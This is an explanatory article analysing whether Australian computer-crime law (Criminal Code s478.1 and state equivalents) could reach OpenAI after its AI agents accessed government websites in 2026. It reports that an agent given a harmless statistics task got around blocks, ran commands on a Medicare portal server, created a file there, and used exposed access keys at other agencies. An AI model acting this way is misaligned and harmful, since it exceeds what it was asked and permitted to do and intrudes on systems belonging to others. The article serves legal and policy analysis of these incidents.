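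BOCSAR, VAHI and the NPWS are state bodies, so the federal scheme generally does not apply to them. New South Wales has had a similar scheme for its own agencies since November 2023. It also applies only when personal information is involved and serious harm is likely, so it would probably exclude operational logs and fire totals. In Victoria, by contrast, the information commissioner expects state departments to report security incidents above a fairly low level of impact, whether or not they involve personal information. The use of VAHI's key could therefore be reportable even if the agents saw only survey averages.

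Australia's privacy commissioner, who works within the federal information commissioner's office, does not appear to have said publicly whether any of the incidents was a notifiable breach. The agencies make that decision first, but if the office believes a notifiable breach has occurred, it can direct an agency to notify people.

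## Whether the access was unauthorised

The word "unauthorised" appears in privacy law, criminal law and most public statements about these incidents, but not always with the same meaning. It can mean that the website's owner did not permit the access, that OpenAI did not intend it, or that the law prohibits it.

Access can be unauthorised in one of these senses and not in another. If OpenAI's staff had told the agent to break into the Medicare portal, OpenAI would have authorised the intrusion but Services Australia would not have. The NPWS may not object to an agent requesting unadvertised totals from its fire-history service, even though OpenAI had not intended the agent to do so. Owners can also use a website's terms of use to forbid many things that are not crimes, such as copying pages.

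### What each party meant

Headlines credited Anthony Albanese with announcing a hack, but ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) quotes him as using the words "infiltrated" and "unauthorized access". His government owns the portal, so he presumably meant that it had not permitted the access. He also said that the agent had kept meeting blocks and "found a way around" them. This is a stronger claim than lack of permission, because an owner can refuse permission without putting up a block.

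OpenAI has mostly described its own intentions. The table gives the main phrases and their likely meanings, including one from a lawyer, Blaine Hattie.

| Speaker | Words | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Albanese, 24 September | "Unauthorised access" | The owner did not permit it |
| OpenAI's spokesperson, 24 September | "Actions we did not intend" | OpenAI did not intend it |
| OpenAI's post, 28 September | Actions "we had not authorised it to take" | OpenAI did not permit it |
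| Jason Kwon of OpenAI, 6 October | "In ways they were not directed to" | OpenAI did not ask for it |
| Dave Orr of Anthropic, 6 October | "In some sort of unauthorised way" | The owner did not permit it |
| Hattie, September | "Unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data" | A federal offence |

OpenAI's statement that it had not authorised the model's actions is an apology and an admission that something went wrong. It could also serve as a defence, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had permitted those actions.

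### The federal offence

The closest federal offence is in section 478.1 of the Criminal Code. In the version dated 14 March 2026, published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2026), a person commits it if the person:

- causes unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data;
- intends to cause the access or modification; and
- knows that the access or modification is unauthorised.

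The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

Under the *Cybercrime Act 2001* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2001), which created the offence, access to data includes displaying it, copying it or, if the data is a program, running it. Modification means altering data, removing it or adding to it. Data includes programs, so reading source code counts as access.

Data is restricted if it is held in a computer and an "access control system associated with a function of the computer" limits access to it. In a summary, the Parliament of Australia labels the offence "hacking password protected data". The label is handy but too narrow, because an access control system need not use a password.

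Access is unauthorised if the person is "not entitled to cause" it. The definition therefore concerns the person's right to the data, which the owner normally grants, and not what a developer wanted its software to do. A bad motive does not by itself make access unauthorised. A burglar who uses a public crime map to find quiet streets has not committed this offence, because everyone is entitled to look at the map.

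Under the Code, a person knows that access is unauthorised if they are aware that it is, and is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk that it is and take that risk without justification. Recklessness is enough for any circumstance where the offence does not specify a state of mind, so the prosecution would probably only have to prove recklessness about whether the data was restricted. But section 478.1 requires knowledge that the access was unauthorised, which is the main obstacle to charging OpenAI.

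OpenAI's location in the United States is less of an obstacle, because the offence covers conduct abroad that has results in Australia. The offence can also cover state websites. The 2001 version required a connection with a federal computer, federal data or a telecommunications service, but the 2026 version does not.

New South Wales and Victoria have similar offences. Mondaq's *Unauthorised computer function offences in Australia* describes section 308H of the New South Wales Crimes Act 1900, which has the same elements and two-year maximum penalty. In Victoria, prosecutors must prove much the same things under section 247G of the Crimes Act 1958, according to Criminal Solicitors Melbourne's *Unauthorised Access to or Modification of Restricted Data*.

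### Applying the offence to the five sites

No court has considered any of these incidents, so this section is an analysis of the wording of the offence, not a legal finding. Leaving AI aside, the first question is whether a person who did what the agents did would have accessed restricted data without being entitled to it.

| Site | What the person would have done | Was the data restricted? | Did the owner withhold permission? |
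|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Run commands on the server | Probably | Almost certainly |
| BOCSAR | Used a key that the site gives every browser | Doubtful | Unclear for the logs |
| VAHI | Used an exposed key | Probably | Depends on why VAHI created the key |
| NPWS | Sent an unadvertised query | Probably not | Unclear |
| AIHW | Tried and failed to get past controls | Unclear | Probably |

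Services Australia's Medicare portal offered visitors a form for requesting statistics, which did not entitle them to run commands. Whether the data was restricted is less clear. OpenAI said in its email that its model had needed no "private account or password", so a defence lawyer could argue that nothing controlled access to the files. A prosecutor could reply that the server normally gave visitors only finished reports and kept its code and settings out of reach. The prosecutor has the better argument, because hackers often get in through flawed controls, and the offence would cover very little if those did not count. A court would still need evidence of how Services Australia had set up the server.

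The test file on that server raises the possibility of a more serious charge, because creating a file adds data, which counts as modification. Section 477.2 carries up to ten years in prison for a person who modifies data, knows that the modification is unauthorised, and is reckless about whether it will impair the data or access to it. The data need not be restricted, and the modification need not do damage. However, a small test file is unlikely to create a substantial risk of impairment. The main obstacle also remains, because recklessness is enough only for the impairment, and the person must still know that the modification is unauthorised.

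BOCSAR's mapping tool gives its credential to every visitor, so the credential probably does not restrict access at all. Visitors are entitled to see the crime figures, but it is unclear whether they are also entitled to see the operational logs. According to Armstrong Legal, New South Wales courts generally look at policy documents to decide whether access was authorised, especially when the person got it through a job. If BOCSAR's policies do not mention the logs, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a visitor was not entitled to see them, because the system gave them to anyone who asked.

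VAHI's case could be easier to settle, because its policies may show who the key was for. If it was for staff, the data is probably restricted, and finding the key does not entitle a stranger to use it. If it was for the public, using it to read published figures was not unauthorised.

The agent's query to the NPWS fire-history service was probably not an offence, although the department could reasonably say that it had not authorised the query. OpenAI's account does not mention any access control on the service, and without one the data was not restricted.

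OpenAI says that its agents did not get past the AIHW's controls, so any offence involving those controls could only be an attempt. Attempting the section 478.1 offence is an offence because, unlike section 477.1, that section does not exclude attempts. But an attempt requires intention or knowledge for every element, so recklessness about whether the data was restricted would no longer be enough. The data may not have been restricted if the controls only blocked automated visitors.

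### The argument for charging OpenAI

Any prosecution would most likely concern the Medicare portal. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, says Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company". Walsh wants OpenAI's officers held accountable and says the company could easily have prevented the hacks, for example by disconnecting its computers from the internet. Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University's computing school, says letting the hack go unchallenged would "set a poor social precedent". McKay also finds the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous, because "the models are programmed to overcome obstacles".

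Neither of them set out a legal case. Under section 478.1, it would need these premises:

1. The agent's activity gave OpenAI access to restricted data on the Medicare server.
2. OpenAI was not entitled to that access.
3. OpenAI caused the access.
4. OpenAI intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised.
5. A prosecution would be in the public interest.

The evidence for premises 1 and 2 is fairly good, for the reasons given above.

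#### Whether OpenAI caused the access

An AI model is not a legal person, so no one can charge it with an offence. Section 12.2 of the Code treats what a company's employees, agents and officers do in the course of their work as the company's own conduct. But an AI model is not OpenAI's "agent" in the Code's sense, which is a person with authority to act for the company.

OpenAI could still be liable. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.2 Physical elements*, part of an official guide for lawyers, explains that most offences need a human to act for the company, but some do not. For example, a company can cause pollution by letting it escape from its plant, and the prosecutor need not identify a responsible individual. Requests that leave OpenAI's computers and break into someone else's seem rather similar.

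A prosecutor could also point to the employees who gave the model its tools and started the run. A person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and the access would not have happened without what these employees did. So OpenAI probably caused the access in the legal sense, although its staff had only asked for a health statistic.

#### Whether OpenAI knew

Hattie, a principal at Sutton Laurence King Lawyers, told Information Age that AI agents are "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent cannot have intent or knowledge in law, so a prosecutor would have to prove them in the person or company that deployed it. Hattie expects this to be very difficult when the agent does something its operator did not direct or foresee. Hattie did not say whether an offence had occurred.

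The public evidence supports this objection. OpenAI's staff set a harmless question, and its security team had documented the intrusion only by August. Unless somebody was watching the run in June, probably no one at OpenAI knew then that the model had entered the server. The model's transcript may include a statement that the files were off limits, but that would not count as knowledge held by an employee who had never read it.

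McKay's remark about obstacles is relevant because a company that trains models to be persistent can expect them to push against barriers. But the company can expect some agents to cause trouble somewhere without knowing that one of them is getting unauthorised access to a particular server.

In criminal law, a person who uses someone else as an instrument can be guilty of the resulting crime. The Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency* gives the example of a 19th-century mother who gave a nurse poison, saying it was medicine for her baby. The nurse did not give it to the baby, but a five-year-old boy found it and did. The mother was guilty of murder because the law treated the boy's act as hers and she had meant the baby to die. This rule would not help to convict OpenAI, because it applies to the conduct of "another person", which a model is not, and because whoever uses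 the instrument must still have the required state of mind.

### Replies based on recklessness and corporate culture

A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI was reckless to give an experimental model live internet access without its full safeguards. The prosecutor would have to prove that people at the company were aware of a substantial risk before 19 June. Outside researchers found hacking attempts from as early as May, but OpenAI began its review only in July, so the prosecutor would need evidence, such as internal messages, that staff had noticed something earlier.

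Proof of recklessness would not be enough for section 478.1, which requires knowledge. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* reproduces the rule that a prosecutor cannot prove a company's knowledge by showing that its board or a senior manager was reckless.

The Code's rules on corporate culture look more promising. A company is at fault if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. One way to prove this is to show that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law in question, or that the company failed to create a culture that required people to obey that law. A prosecutor could argue that a company with a culture of compliance would have watched its agents more closely.

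However, according to the Attorney-General's Department, a company's culture can only pass an individual's guilty state of mind on to the company. In its example, a crane driver at a construction firm with poor safety standards breaches those standards and kills a co-worker. The firm might be guilty of manslaughter, which requires only negligence, but it could not be guilty of murder unless the driver had the state of mind required for murder. On this reading, OpenAI's culture is irrelevant unless someone at OpenAI intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

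The legal scholar Eric Colvin disagrees. He argues that the fault can be "located in the culture of the corporation" even if no individual has it, so a prosecutor would not need to find an employee who knew. Courts do not have to follow the department's guide, so a prosecutor could try Colvin's argument. The prosecutor would still have to show a culture of tolerating unauthorised access to computers, since general carelessness about AI safety would not be enough.

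These rules are difficult even in ordinary cases. When the federal attorney-general asked for a review of them, the terms of reference referred to "the complexity of this regime" (Australian Law Reform Commission [ALRC], 2020).

Walsh's complaint is in effect one of negligence, which fits the known facts best. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence* explains that a company can be negligent even if no individual in it was, and that inadequate supervision of its staff can be evidence of this. But negligence is not enough for the section 478.1 offence either.

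On the public evidence, a charge over the Medicare portal would probably fail because the prosecutor could not prove knowledge. Records showing that an employee watched the intrusion and let it continue would change this. An instruction from a senior manager that agents could bypass access controls would also change it, although OpenAI could still defend itself by proving that it had taken proper care to prevent this.

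The knowledge requirement makes a company harder to convict if it does not monitor its agents, because it learns less about what they do. OpenAI's new monitoring makes it easier to hold the company responsible in future, because staff who receive an alert that an agent is breaking into a website and do not stop it would struggle to claim that they did not know.

### Whether a prosecution would be worthwhile

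Australian prosecutors consider the public interest as well as the chance of a conviction. The penalty for OpenAI would be small. As the Attorney-General's Department's *12.1 General principles* explains, a company can be guilty of an offence that carries only a prison term, and the court can fine it instead. Federal law converts the two-year maximum for section 478.1 as follows:

24 months × 5 = 120 penalty units for an individual

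120 × 5 = 600 penalty units for a company

A penalty unit was A$330 in June 2026, so the maximum fine would be A$198,000 per offence. OpenAI was spending about A$717,000 a day on reviewing its agents' records in October, so the maximum fine for one offence would equal less than seven hours of that spending.

The main reason to prosecute would therefore be McKay's argument that ignoring the intrusion would set a bad precedent. A conviction would establish that companies are responsible for what their agents do, and it would damage OpenAI's reputation much more than its finances. An acquittal could instead suggest that the present law does not cover accidents of this kind.

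There is also a practical argument against charges. Nobody in Australia had noticed the intrusion until OpenAI reported it, and other companies might be slower to report their own incidents if OpenAI's email led to a conviction. This argument would be weaker if Australia made reporting compulsory.

Holding OpenAI's officers accountable, as Walsh has called for, would be harder. An individual could in principle go to prison, but a prosecutor would have to prove that that person had helped to cause the access, had intended it and had known it was unauthorised. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI meets these conditions.

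### Where matters stand in December 2026

Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences". According to Information Age, the government's taskforce on the incident was to consider possible responses by law enforcement and parliament. While investigations were under way, Services Australia would not say whether it would go to the police. OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it expected to have broken any laws.

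On 25 September, Martin said a referral to the Australian Federal Police was possible. Since then, there appear to have been no public reports of a referral or a police investigation. Information Age reports that on 6 October the government was still considering whether the intrusion had broken Australian law. The government does not appear to have announced a conclusion, and it has not charged OpenAI or any of the company's staff.

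The government was also reviewing its own IT and cyber security systems in October. This may be the "rapid review" by government agencies that Information Age mentioned on 1 December. Such a review could help establish whether the Medicare files were restricted data, but it would not show what anyone at OpenAI knew.

The government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. In September, Information Age reported that the government also expected to have national standards for AI and data centres that year, possibly with a duty to report accidental hacks. Greens senator Mehreen Faruqi wants Australia to stop building data centres until it has suitable rules for AI.

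It is unclear whether the legislation will change the computer offences. Parliament could deal with the problem of knowledge by making it an offence to deploy an agent recklessly or negligently, or by letting a regulator seek civil penalties from companies that fail to control their agents. Either would fit the Medicare case better than section 478.1 does. But Australian parliaments rarely make new offences retrospective, so a law passed in 2027 would almost certainly not apply to what OpenAI's agents did in June 2026.

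According to Mondaq's *Does logging into another persons social media account amount to a criminal offence*, New South Wales prosecutors must start a case under the state's offence within 12 months of the alleged conduct. They therefore have until June 2027 to start one over BOCSAR and the NPWS. The federal offence has no such deadline.
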